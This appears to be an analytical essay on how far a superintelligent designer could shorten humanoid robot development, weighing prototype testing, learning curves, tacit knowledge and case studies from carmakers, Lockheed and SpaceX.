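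Some facts about how a machine will be used do not exist until it arrives. Workers may find a quicter way to load it, or managers may give it jobs that nobody planned, and someone has to observe these changes as they happen. In a companion study, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) found that different settings gave problem solvers different clues, ideas and resources. An engineer beside the production line, for example, can see what the operator was doing when a fault occurred, though the laboratory may have better instruments.

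Robot makers can send their engineers recordings of joint angles, motor currents and video from every robot they deploy, and a superintelligence could study all of it within minutes. Tesla plans to lease its first robots to commercial customers instead of selling them, so that it can take them back and upgrade the mechanical parts when it finds a problem. Fast analysis of the data would shorten the delay after a failure, but the robot still has to work in the customer's building until something goes wrong.

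### From a product that works to wide use

A product can work in the field for years without spreading quickly, as Starship's delivery robots have. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Timothy Lee does not claim to know why they spread slowly, though he doubts that the hardware needed a major breakthrough. One possible explanation he gives is that the robots needed many small improvements to become reliable and easy to repair, in which case a better designer could have shortened the delay. Another is that delivering lunches earned too little. In that case, a superintelligence might have helped by making the robots cheaper, but it could not have made customers pay more.

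Commercial competition can also keep humanoids out of the places where their makers would learn most. Lee argues that for most tasks, a cheaper and tougher machine can already do 90% of the work if a person puts the box of parts next to it. A factory manager who chooses that machine gets a better result today, but the humanoid's maker gets no working hours or failures to study. A maker can get that experience by leasing robots at a loss or by using them in its own factories, as Tesla does.

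### Could a designer with all the records have foreseen the faults?

Most of these faults involve known physics, which suggests that human engineers missed warnings that were already available. Industrial robots have had moving cables for decades, so a designer with every maker's repair records could have known how often such cables fail. That designer might have left moving cables out of Figure 02, and the forearm might then have survived its time at BMW. A designer can also predict motor heating if it knows how hard and how often the joint will work.

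Other faults would have been harder to foresee. No supplier had made Optimus's custom gears in large numbers, so there were no records of what would go wrong. The exact error of a new fixture depends on how a workshop made and installed it. A designer could have expected some misalignment and added adjustable supports or extra measuring equipment, but would not have known which station needed them most.

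The hand is a different kind of problem because Tesla foresaw the difficulty but lacked a solution. Its managers called the hand and forearm the hardest part of the robot in October 2025, and they were still changing the design a year later. A superintelligence might find a solution much sooner, perhaps a simpler hand for factory work, since Binder argues that many jobs don't need human-like fingers. It would still have to find out how long the new hand lasted.

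The published cases are also a biased sample. If Figure's engineers predicted a weak bearing and replaced it on the drawing, there was no fault to write about, so these accounts understate how much people already foresee. But hindsight also makes failures seem easier to predict than they were. After a forearm has failed, its cables look like an obvious risk, but a careful reviewer could have named hundreds of other plausible risks in the same robot. Designing out all of them would have made the robot heavier, slower or more expensive.

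Better use of existing knowledge could plausibly have prevented the forearm fault and much of the Model 3 delay, and reduced the trouble with the Optimus assembly line. The evidence for a similar saving on hands is weaker. Preventing the forearm fault could have saved up to one hardware generation if nothing else had required a new robot, but Figure 03 included many other changes.

### What little-used bodies can show

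Cotra suspects that robots' control systems limit them more than their bodies do. Coefficient Giving reports that training data appears to be the main constraint on robots that handle objects. Optimus needs several days of training for basic tasks and works only in closely supervised areas. If weak software keeps robots from doing much work, nobody has been able to measure how much their bodies could do.

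Good software could quickly produce more evidence. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Ten thousand robots would together run for 1,250 hours, Figure's total at BMW, in less than eight minutes. They would soon reveal rare random faults and bad batches of parts, but finding out whether a hand lasts a month would still take a month.

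A superintelligent controller might also make the same body last longer. It could grip no harder than necessary, place the feet gently and slow a joint down before its motor overheated. Some of the damage that engineers now blame on weak parts may come from clumsy control. But a capable controller would also make robots useful enough to work all day, with heavier tools and rougher materials, and that work might cause faults that today's light duties never do. Current failure records could therefore make robot hardware look either worse or better than it is.

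The limited use of remote-controlled robots is some evidence that existing robot bodies aren't good enough for most jobs. A person can already supply the judgement that a robot lacks, and companies could hire operators cheaply in many places, so more companies would presumably use robots this way if the bodies were good enough. The argument isn't conclusive, because operators feel little of what the robot touches, their commands arrive with a delay, and a robot that needs a full-time operator saves little labour. Tesla's unfinished robots in 2025 are clearer evidence of a hardware limit, because they had no hands and couldn't have picked up a battery with any controller.

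## Could a better designer need fewer experiments?

A better designer could skip experiments whose results are already on record or follow from known physics. Most of the faults at Figure and Tesla seem to have been predictable in this way. Other results depend on details that have to be measured, such as how a new grease ages or how a particular machine grinds a gear. How many prototypes a superintelligence could avoid depends on how much of robot development consists of such measurements, and on how far a clever design can make them unnecessary.

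### Thinking instead of trying

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2008 that people learn far less from their observations than they could. In his story *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker once a second. The flickers encode a picture of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. A second picture follows ten years later, and then more. After the third, physicists revise their theory of how the pictured objects move, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

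Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using all the information in his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose a gear tooth has broken and there are 1,000 equally likely explanations. Ten yes-or-no tests could identify the right one, since 2^10 is 1,024, but only if each test splits the remaining explanations in half. A test that the gear has a 99% chance of passing yields only about 0.08 bits on average. A superintelligence could therefore save rounds of testing by choosing tests whose results it could not predict. The limit doesn't determine how long each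 test takes, though, and a single yes-or-no answer about wear can take three months.

Kokotajlo's example is closer to engineering. Modern engineers could succeed on their first attempt at building a rope bridge to carry 100 men across a chasm, because they have physics and precise measurements. He guesses that ancient builders would have failed about a thousand times first, building bridges that broke or used too much rope. Food scientists who detect a toxic chemical in a new product can add a cooking step to remove it, while a traditional culture might take thousands of years to find the same step by chance.

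The modern bridge also relies on earlier experiments. Somebody pulled samples of rope until they broke, and later engineers can look up the results. They can also use thicker rope than their calculations require, which does a bridge little harm. A robot's knee has to be light, which limits how much extra material its designer can add, and engineers can't look up how long a newly shaped gear will last in a new grease.

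### What a falling apple leaves out

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the webcam passage is wrong, or at least misleading. An AI could learn a lot from the first few frames, including that the red patch is an object moving in three dimensions. But after 20 frames of steady acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing.

Longer recordings would not help, because the attraction that Newton's theory predicts between two apples is too small to see. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. In a video, they fall side by side without moving closer together, which looks like evidence against Newton. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction with purpose-built equipment, including a 160-kilogram ball, a sensitive twisting balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and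 some grass are computer graphics from software that contains neither theory of gravity.

The two writers' claims are largely compatible. Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence would think of the right theory, and titotal showed that the superintelligence could not tell from the webcam video whether that theory was right. An engineer needs to know which explanation is right. Avoiding the fault in Figure 02's forearm, for example, required knowing which risks mattered most. But a robot designer starts with far more evidence than a few frames of video, and titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws of physics much faster.

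Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it is impossible to get good at most things without practice. He is criticising the idea that AI systems could improve themselves inside a data centre until they were superintelligent at everything. Reed thinks that most tasks have no suitable examples to learn from, because people write descriptions and advice but seldom record the steps of the work. This is his answer to the common reply that future models will learn from far fewer examples. He says that the AI model Claude writes convincingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Programming is an exception because the written code is the work itself.

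Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because an AI that has never done a task can't tell whether simulated practice is improving its real performance. He points to SWE-Bench, a programming test, where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. He adds that nobody can simulate what customers will want, because customers reveal their preferences only when they choose.

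Reed warns that he often makes his claims flippantly. Much of his argument is about whether superintelligence will arrive before AI has spread through the economy, but that part doesn't apply if we assume a superintelligent engineer. Customers' preferences also matter less for a gearbox, because its wear doesn't depend on who buys it. His point about missing records is more relevant, because a drawing of a gear doesn't include the adjustments a workshop made before its machines could produce it. Current models also need feedback, as GPT-6 Astra's results in FunCADBench showed.

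### How often would the first build work?

Suppose a robot has n new details, such as a seal, a cable bend or the fit of a bearing, and each has an independent chance p of a fault that nobody foresaw. The chance that the first build has no such fault is:

P(no unforeseen fault) = (1 − p)^n

| New details | Chance of a fault in each | Average number of faults | Chance of a fault-free first build |
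|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 37% |

A designer who is ten times better at avoiding faults raises the chance from 37% to 90% on the same robot. If the designer then attempts a robot with ten times as many new details, the chance falls back to 37%. Kokotajlo's slightly improved humanoid would get the full benefit of the better designer, while the designs "generations ahead" in *AI 2027* could have enough new details to cancel it.

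If each of the roughly 10,000 parts in Tesla's Optimus counted as a new detail, a designer would have to cut the 0.5% chance of a fault in each about 475-fold to have a 90% chance of a fault-free first build. The actual requirement is much lower because many of the parts are screws and other components with a long record. With only 200 new details, a hundredfold improvement would already give a 99% chance, so a 475-fold improvement would add little.

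The model assumes that faults are independent, but faults can share a cause. Suppose the 200 details fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group depends on one assumption, such as the friction of a new grease. If each assumption has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong assumption makes all ten of its details fail, the average number of faults is still one. The first build is then fault-free 90% of the time, but a build that fails has at least ten faults.

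Details that are sound on their own can also clash. Two hundred details form 19,900 pairs, and if each pair has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a fault, the chance of a fault-free first build falls from 37% to about 14%. Some chips fail this way even though every block passed its checks. A superintelligence might have its greatest advantage here, because it could examine every pair, while human teams usually each design only part of a robot.

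Even if a robot were built without faults, engineers would still have to test it long enough to find that out.

### Would superintelligence shift the learning curve or steepen it?

Makers go on learning after the first build, and the best-known measure of this is Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output:

cost ∝ (cumulative output)^(−α)

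*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) puts the typical cost reduction at 20% per doubling, so α is about 0.32. The law describes cost, not development time, but it gives some idea of how much a maker learns from each unit.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson debated online what superintelligence would do to this curve. Davidson and Hadshar's forecast included estimates that production must double 1 to 2.5 times to halve the cost of hardware, and 0.2 times to halve the cost of computer chips. Kokotajlo expected a superintelligence to need fewer doublings in both cases, because it could learn faster from fewer experiments and less hands-on experience.

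Davidson's intuition was that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each experiment and each robot. The number of doublings would then stay the same, and the gain would come only once, when AI took over from people. Doubling production at that moment would have the effect of a twentyfold increase, and afterwards the old pattern would resume. AI would need only 10 billion robots to reach a stage that people would reach with 100 billion.

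If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, learning ten times as much cuts it by about 52% at any given output, since 10^(−0.32) is about 0.48. In Kokotajlo's version, the cut per doubling would itself rise, for instance to 30%.

| Growth in cumulative output | People, 20% per doubling | Tenfold learning, 20% per doubling | Steeper curve, 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% | 100% |
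| 10 times | 48% | 23% | 31% |
| 100 times | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 11% | 5% | 3% |

The steeper curve overtakes the shifted one only after output has grown about 47-fold. A company that builds a few dozen prototypes before launch would therefore benefit at least as much from a single tenfold gain as from a permanently steeper curve.

Kokotajlo challenged the idea that intelligence only shifts the curve by a fixed factor. He imagined mediocre ten-year-olds making robots with their wealthy parents' money. If a tenfold shift were the only effect of their lower intelligence, their robots should be as good and as cheap at a million a year as Tesla's at 100,000. He doubted this, and predicted that data on car companies would show somewhat different slopes.

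Davidson thought the children might never make a working robot, or might stop learning while their robots were still hugely expensive. By analogy, people might stop improving at a point where a superintelligence could continue. He agreed that car companies' slopes could differ for a while, because the companies start with different technology or learn different amounts per unit. But he expected the slopes to become the same over a large enough increase in output.

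Davidson also thought a permanently steeper curve had strange consequences. In the example above, a superintelligence on the steeper curve would gain as much from a thousandfold increase in output as people would from a 62,000-fold increase. Its advantage would also keep growing, and he saw no reason why it should. Kokotajlo replied that this happens whenever one learner reaches a plateau and another doesn't. He suggested that the price of firewood probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, while production rose enormously, until people mechanised logging. His rope bridge was another example, because the modern builders needed one attempt instead of a thousand.

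By the end, Davidson and Kokotajlo were closer to agreement. Davidson guessed that curves flatten near the limits of a technology, and that makers then need research to move to a new technology. He agreed that AI's advantage could become extreme if people reached a plateau before AI did. AI might also discover better ways to organise development, much as people discovered the scientific method, and could then learn perhaps 10,000 times as much as people do. Davidson would still count this as a single huge gain, though it would look like a steeper curve if it came gradually. Kokotajlo expected both steeper curves and several separate gains.

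#### What determines the slope

McNerney and colleagues modelled makers who pick a part at random, try a new version and keep it if the total cost falls. Suppose the possible costs of a part are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random new version beats a current cost of c with probability c, so halving the cost also halves the chance of the next improvement. If changing the part also changes two others, the chance falls with the cube of the cost, and halving the cost makes the next improvement eight times rarer. This leads to a simple result:

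α = 1/(γ × d)

Here d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part being changed, and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. Trying ten times as many ideas per robot changes neither number, so it only shifts the curve, as Davidson expected. But a designer can steepen the curve by making the parts less dependent on each other. If γ is 1, reducing d from three to two raises the cost reduction per doubling from 21% to 29%.

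A superintelligence could plausibly design parts that can be changed independently, such as a wrist that engineers can change without redesigning the forearm. The model probably understates what else a superintelligence could do, because it treats design changes as random, and good engineers don't choose changes at random. But when some parts are harder to improve than others, the slowest part to improve eventually limits how fast the whole product improves, which is discouraging for a robot whose hands are much harder to improve than its legs.

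*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) further supports Davidson's view, attributing the shape of a learning curve mainly to how often different situations occur and only secondarily to the learner. In its simplest model, a learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time. If there are 100 equally common situations, the learner has a 63% chance of already knowing the next one after 100 trials, and a 95% chance after 300. Rare situations take much longer to learn because they take longer to appear. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cycles has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000, however capable the observer is.

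But Novikov points out that the model leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply a lesson from one situation to another. Kokotajlo's argument relies on this ability, because it is how the modern bridge builders succeeded at the first attempt. Novikov also shows that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so even if car companies had different slopes, this would not prove that some of them learned more intelligently.

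Dutton and Thomas found in a 1984 review, cited in *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), that the vast majority of learning rates were between 5% and 40% per doubling. Rates of 20% and 30% are therefore both ordinary, but the range doesn't show how much a smarter maker could raise the rate for a given product.

Costs can also plateau because a product's parts get cheaper at different rates. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes this for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water. The parts that get cheaper quickly soon make up little of the total cost, so the total then falls at close to the rate of the slower parts. Suppose half of a robot's cost falls by 30% each time cumulative production doubles, and the other half by 10%. After ten doublings, the slower half makes up 93% of the cost, and the next doubling saves less than 12%, compared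 with 20% at the start. A superintelligence might replace the slower parts with a new technology, but the new parts would need their own prototypes and life tests.

Learning more from each robot would not make wear appear any sooner, so a faster learner would save more robots than time.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that could limit these returns, and each has an equivalent in robot development.

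| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | Equivalent for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals | A 2,000-hour gearbox test |
| Need for data | Too few accelerator results to choose between theories in particle physics | No long-term data on a new artificial skin |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies moving under each other's gravity | The exact path of a tumbling robot |
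| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Safety standards and approvals |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Carbon takes time to diffuse into steel |

Intrinsic complexity is probably the easiest of these to design around. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a prediction doubles every second, measuring the starting position 1,000 times more accurately keeps the prediction useful for only about ten seconds longer. But a robot doesn't need to predict its path ten seconds ahead if it can measure its position and correct its balance many times a second.

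Amodei expects some of the other limits to loosen over time. AI could invent a laboratory test that replaces slow animal experiments, or help improve the rules for clinical trials. A sensor that detects early wear in a gearbox would similarly speed up robot development.

Amodei's main estimate is that AI will achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one, because too many things would have to work the first time, including new microscopes and expensive laboratories. He thinks that experiments and hardware design have an unavoidable delay and need an "irreducible" number of repetitions to learn what can't be deduced logically. AI could run many experiments at once and learn more from each round before choosing the next. This helps a whole field of science more than the design of a single robot, because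 many discoveries don't depend on each other, while the gears, housing and motor of a joint have to work together.

Readers of the essay objected that it assumes too weak an AI. Amodei describes millions of copies that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. One reader saw no argument for why AI should stop near that level in the following five to ten years. Another asked how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks were unavoidable when AI could think about them far more than all of civilisation has thought about any topic. A third suggested that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei had already accepted in a footnote that AI would probably build more powerful AI, but he expected this to have less effect than people imagine because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effect.

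The objection is strong where there are many ways around a limit. A superintelligence could find a faster supplier, a better sensor or a design that needs no new material. The objection is weaker for the life test of a new gearbox.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some of the missing data exists only as tacit knowledge, practical know-how that skilled workers have never written down and may find hard to explain. In his debate with Cotra, Timothy Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and he believes other industries depend on similar knowledge.

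Cotra replies that AI would already have this knowledge, because companies will train AI on it to profit from automating the work. Cotra adds that a more generally intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and then improve through efficient trial and error.

Timothy Lee agrees that companies will try, but isn't sure they would gain much. He expects factories to have automated most of the routine work already, and to keep people partly because machines break down and need someone with rare knowledge to fix them. Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra, asked about the many suppliers further up the supply chain, where companies may have less reason to train an AI on each process. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of that work.

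Her second reply supports needing fewer experiments rather than none, since an AI that starts badly and improves still has to make some bad parts. But Timothy Lee's example assumes harsher conditions than a robot maker would face, because the skilled workers would still be there. A superintelligence could ask a gear grinder how to recognise a bad cut, watch the work through cameras and record the machine's settings and vibration. It could do this in hundreds of workshops at once, if their owners agreed, and leave the hardest jobs to people.

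Tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle for a company that builds its own gear factory than for one that buys gears from an experienced supplier. Even a complete record of how one workshop operates might not be enough for a new one, because its machines may need different settings.

### Overlooked, uncalculated and unmeasured facts

How many experiments a superintelligence could avoid depends on why the designer doesn't know something. Sometimes the fact is already on record, but nobody has seen why it matters. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. People took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The yellow circuit boards in von Hippel and Tyre's study are a smaller example.

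A superintelligence could avoid such faults without an experiment once it had the information. The main obstacle would be access, because robot makers have commercial reasons to keep their failure records private. An AI working for one company might therefore repeat a mistake that a competitor had already documented. Sharing these records could reduce the number of prototypes needed by more than making the designer even smarter would.

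Other facts, such as whether a motor will overheat, follow from known physics, but nobody has done the calculations. A superintelligence could do them for every joint and task, and check thousands of pairs of parts for clashes. It could replace a prototype with a calculation wherever the equations were practical to solve and it had the inputs. Where an input was uncertain, a bench test of a single part would often be enough.

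Designers need measurements to learn facts about particular materials or places. Some measurements can be reused in later robots, such as how a grease ages. Others apply to only one place, such as how far a fixture in one factory is out of line. A superintelligence could work out which unknowns matter most and measure them early. It could also choose designs that depend less on the exact values, such as an adjustable fixture or a stronger bearing.

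In the first-build model, each new detail has a 0.5% chance of a fault. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of that come from overlooked facts, 0.2 from missing calculations and 0.1 from missing measurements. These shares are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If a superintelligence prevented every fault of the first two kinds, the chance of a fault-free first build with 200 new details would rise from 37% to 82%. With 2,000 new details, it would still be only 14%.

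Testing samples of the new materials and parts before the first build would raise both figures, if the company started the slowest tests early enough.

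## How much shorter could a whole robot programme become?

If design took no time at all, a typical two-year robot programme would still take about 17 months. If the designer also needed half as many prototypes, that could fall to about 13 months. Getting to six months would require much faster workshops, toolmakers and tests as well. Human companies have already made some of these savings, and their experience shows which are realistic and what tends to go wrong.

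### How Chinese carmakers halved their development time

China's new electric-car makers take about 24 months from concept to launch, compared with 40 to 50 months or more at older companies, according to McKinsey's *Automotive product development*. AFP reports similar figures from the consulting firm Bain, with 24 to 30 months against 48 to 54. A spokesman for the Chinese brand Zeekr told AFP that some of its models took 15 months. Foreign companies can work at this pace too. Carscoops' *Chinese Brands Got So Fast At Developing New Cars* (2026) reports that Renault developed its electric Twingo in China in 21 months.

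McKinsey estimated how much time each of the fast companies' practices saves.

| Practice | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More virtual and automated testing | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house, closer work with suppliers | 3–4 |
| Starting tools earlier, using soft tools for trial parts | 1–4 |
| Fewer models, more reused parts | 1–3 |
| Faster decisions | 1–3 |

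The savings add up to 18 to 35 months, but the actual gap is 16 to 26 months, so some of the savings probably overlap. Testing is the largest saving. Chinese carmakers do 65% of their testing in software, compared with 40% to 50% elsewhere, and McKinsey estimates that making full use of virtual testing can halve the number of physical prototypes.

Long hours and large workforces also help. Reuters' *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla* puts the workforce of BYD, China's largest carmaker, at about 900,000, nearly as many as Toyota and Volkswagen combined. BYD subsidises housing, transport and schools at its headquarters to encourage a life centred on work, and its staff reportedly work 12 hours a day, six days a week. That is 1.8 times a 40-hour week, and the older companies' development times are longer by about the same factor. The match is partly a coincidence, since longer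 working hours don't speed up durability tests, but better methods probably don't explain the whole difference. An AI that never stops working would extend this advantage.

Some companies are now trying to develop a car in 12 months. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) reports that this leaves some suppliers three or four months to develop and verify their parts. Wang Xianbin, of Gasgoo's research institute, said that once a company has cut everything else, only verification is left to cut.

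One carmaker simulated 8,000 of its 10,000 door-handle tests, according to China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026). During a heatwave in Chongqing this summer, many owners of one brand reported leaking air suspension. These individual cases don't show that quickly developed cars fail more often than others.

Chinese regulators have nevertheless proposed a minimum for vehicle testing. Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026) describes draft rules that require at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability testing and a year of environmental tests covering two winters and one summer. A test car that covers 1,000 kilometres a day would finish the driving in a month, so the environmental tests would take longer. Companies could use climate chambers instead if the results were at least as good, and this might take less than a year.

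### A jet fighter in 143 days

Lockheed's XP-80, the prototype of America's first operational jet fighter, is a well-known example of a fast hardware project. Waid's *History in Two*, a US Air Force history, reports that the company designed and built it in 143 days in 1943. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Shooting Star*, the team worked in a makeshift building with packing-crate walls and a rented circus tent for a roof, and bought out a local machine shop for its tools. The team also didn't have to develop a jet engine, because it had a British one.

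Lockheed delivered the airframe on 16 November, but debris destroyed the engine when the team first ran it, according to Coletti's Combat Aircraft. The aircraft first flew on 8 January 1944, 53 days after delivery.

The 143 days therefore cover one design and one build. The production version had a different engine and a larger body, and in August 1945, more than two years after the project began, the army grounded it after a series of fatal crashes. Building an alpha prototype of a humanoid in five months is a similar achievement, and it gives equally little indication of when the product will be ready.

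### Is SpaceX five times faster than Blue Origin?

Kokotajlo used the rocket company SpaceX to argue that physical bottlenecks are weaker than people think. He wrote that they evidently haven't stopped SpaceX from moving about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, and that a superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as Musk is of typical competitors. Whether the factor of five is right depends on which milestones one compares.

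| Interval | SpaceX | Blue Origin | Faster company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding to first orbit | 2002 to September 2008 | 2000 to January 2025 | SpaceX, nearly 4 times |
| Announcing the rocket to its first flight | Falcon 9, 57 months | New Glenn, 100 months | SpaceX, 1.8 times |
| First flight to first booster landing | 66 months | 10 months | Blue Origin, 6.6 times |
| First landing to first reuse of a booster | 15 months | 5 months | Blue Origin, 3 times |

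The first row comes close to Kokotajlo's figure, but it exaggerates the difference in engineering speed because Blue Origin was small for many years and began with a rocket for short trips to the edge of space, while SpaceX reached orbit with a much smaller rocket than New Glenn. The second row compares the development of two large rockets more directly, and SpaceX was less than twice as fast in that comparison.

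Blue Origin was faster in the last two rows, probably because SpaceX had already shown that landing and reusing a booster works. The Space Review's *The great launch constraint* (2026) dates New Glenn's first flight with a reused booster to 19 April 2026, five months after that booster first landed. However, *Blue Origin reuses huge New Glenn rocket for 1st time* (2026) notes that the booster had been fitted with new engines. Blue Origin has also been much slower than SpaceX to reach frequent flights. A test accident in May damaged its launch site, and EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) gives January 2027 as the company's target for the next flight, nine months after the last one.

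Even a true factor of five would mainly show that the slower company could have gone faster. It wouldn't show how much faster than SpaceX anyone could go. Musk's robot programme is more relevant, and it has been no faster than its competitors. Tesla took 14 months and then about 30 months between generations of Optimus, while Figure took 14 months between generations of its robot.

### The part that doesn't speed up

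In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that stays slow limits how much faster the whole job can become. If a share p of the time becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). If half of a job never gets faster, the whole job can become at most twice as fast.

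To apply this to a robot, we can write the schedule as:

total time = first design + rounds × (redesign + build + test) + tooling + qualification

An illustrative robot programme lasts 24 months, the top of the 18 to 24 months that Oitzman gives as a usual cycle for humanoids. The first design takes three months. Four prototype rounds follow, each with one month of redesign, one and a half months of building and half a month of testing. Tooling then takes six months and qualification three.

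Design and redesign take up seven of those months, or 29%. A designer ten times as fast as the human team would cut the programme to 17.7 months, achieving 90% of the saving possible from faster design. One 200 times as fast, like the AI in *AI 2027*, would cut it to just over 17 months, and an infinitely fast one to 17.

Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Change | First design | Prototype rounds | Tooling | Qualification | Total months |
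|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 3 | 4 × 3 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Instant design | 0 | 4 × 2 | 6 | 3 | 17 |
| Half as many rounds | 0 | 2 × 2 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Build time cut to a third | 0 | 2 × 1 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Test time halved | 0 | 2 × 0.75 | 6 | 3 | 10.5 |
| Tooling time halved | 0 | 2 × 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Qualification time halved | 0 | 2 × 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |

Better and faster thinking accounts for 11 of the 18 months saved. The other seven need changes in workshops and test laboratories, though a superintelligence could help plan those changes. If the designer were so good that the robot needed no prototypes, ordinary tooling and qualification would still take nine months.

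The savings also overlap. Halving the number of rounds would save a human team six months, but it would save only four months once redesign is instant, because each round is then shorter.

Some of these changes are more plausible than others. McKinsey thinks virtual testing can halve the number of prototypes for cars, which have a long test history. Halving tooling time seems realistic for small moulds, since waiting accounts for at least half of it. Cutting build time to a third leaves about two weeks per prototype. Express gears take seven to 12 days, so this is possible only if the motors arrive equally fast and assembly takes a few days. Halving qualification is the least certain, because it would leave time for only about 1,100 hours of continuous running.

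A team could save more time by ordering the tools before the last prototype round. In the 13-month plan, ordering them after the first round would cut the total to 11 months. If the second round then revealed a fault that required a new tool, the team could lose more than the two months it had gained.

### Can many prototypes at once replace several rounds?

A company could build many variants at the same time, instead of building one prototype, learning from it and building the next. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out when this is worthwhile. In their basic model, exactly one of N candidate designs is right, and a test shows for certain whether a candidate is right. Each test costs c, and each round of testing causes a delay that costs d, however many candidates it includes.

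Testing one candidate at a time keeps the number of prototypes low, because the team can stop as soon as it finds the right one. Testing all of them together takes only one round but wastes prototypes. The best plan usually lies in between, with the following number of batches, rounded down but never less than one:

batches = √(1/4 + 2Nc/d) − 1/2

Suppose there are 30 equally likely designs for a robot's knee, a round takes two months, and two months of delay cost as much as ten prototypes. The formula gives two batches. The team should build 20 of the designs first and the other ten only if none of those works.

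| Plan | Average prototypes built | Average time | Average cost, in prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 15.5 | 31 months | 170.5 |
| 20, then 10 if necessary | 23.3 | 2.7 months | 36.7 |
| All 30 at once | 30 | 2 months | 40 |

If the delay cost at least as much as 30 prototypes, the team should build all 30 at once. A company with a superintelligent designer might well face a delay that expensive, because almost everything else in its programme would be held up until the prototypes were ready.

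#### When later tests depend on earlier ones

In the model, the right design is already on the list. When a prototype fails for an unexpected reason, the next design depends on what engineers learn from the failure. Building 30 variants of the first idea may produce 30 robots with the same fault. One fault can also hide another. If a knee overheats after ten minutes of walking, the team can't find out that a cable in the same leg breaks after 100 hours.

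Some tests have to wait for a result or a part that doesn't exist yet. For example, how strong the wrist has to be depends on the forces that the finished hand can exert. The design validation build needs parts made with production tools, so it can't start until those tools exist, and no number of hand-machined variants can replace it.

Interactions between parts also limit parallel testing, which works best for a robot whose parts depend little on each other. Loch and colleagues borrow the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trying combinations would take about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, someone can set the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. Similarly, a joint with four main parts and five possible versions of each has 625 combinations, but only 20 versions to test if each part can be judged separately.

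Real tests are also less reliable than those in the basic model. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues concluded that unreliable tests make parallel testing more attractive, because engineers learn less from each round. The published version of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* concludes the opposite, so robot makers can't take much guidance from the model on this point.

Testing variants in parallel could plausibly cut the robot schedule from four rounds to two when engineers know what they are unsure about, such as which of several greases or gear shapes is best. It is unlikely to cut the schedule to one round for a robot with many new parts.

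### What would a six-month plan require?

Kokotajlo forecasts a week for design and six months for execution, starting from existing humanoids, so one prototype round might be enough. If design were instant, that round would take two months at ordinary speed. Tooling and qualification would bring the total to 11 months, or six and a half if both took half as long. For a slightly improved robot, his timetable therefore requires toolmakers and test laboratories to work about twice as fast as usual while other teams convert the factories, but prototype workshops could work at their usual speed.

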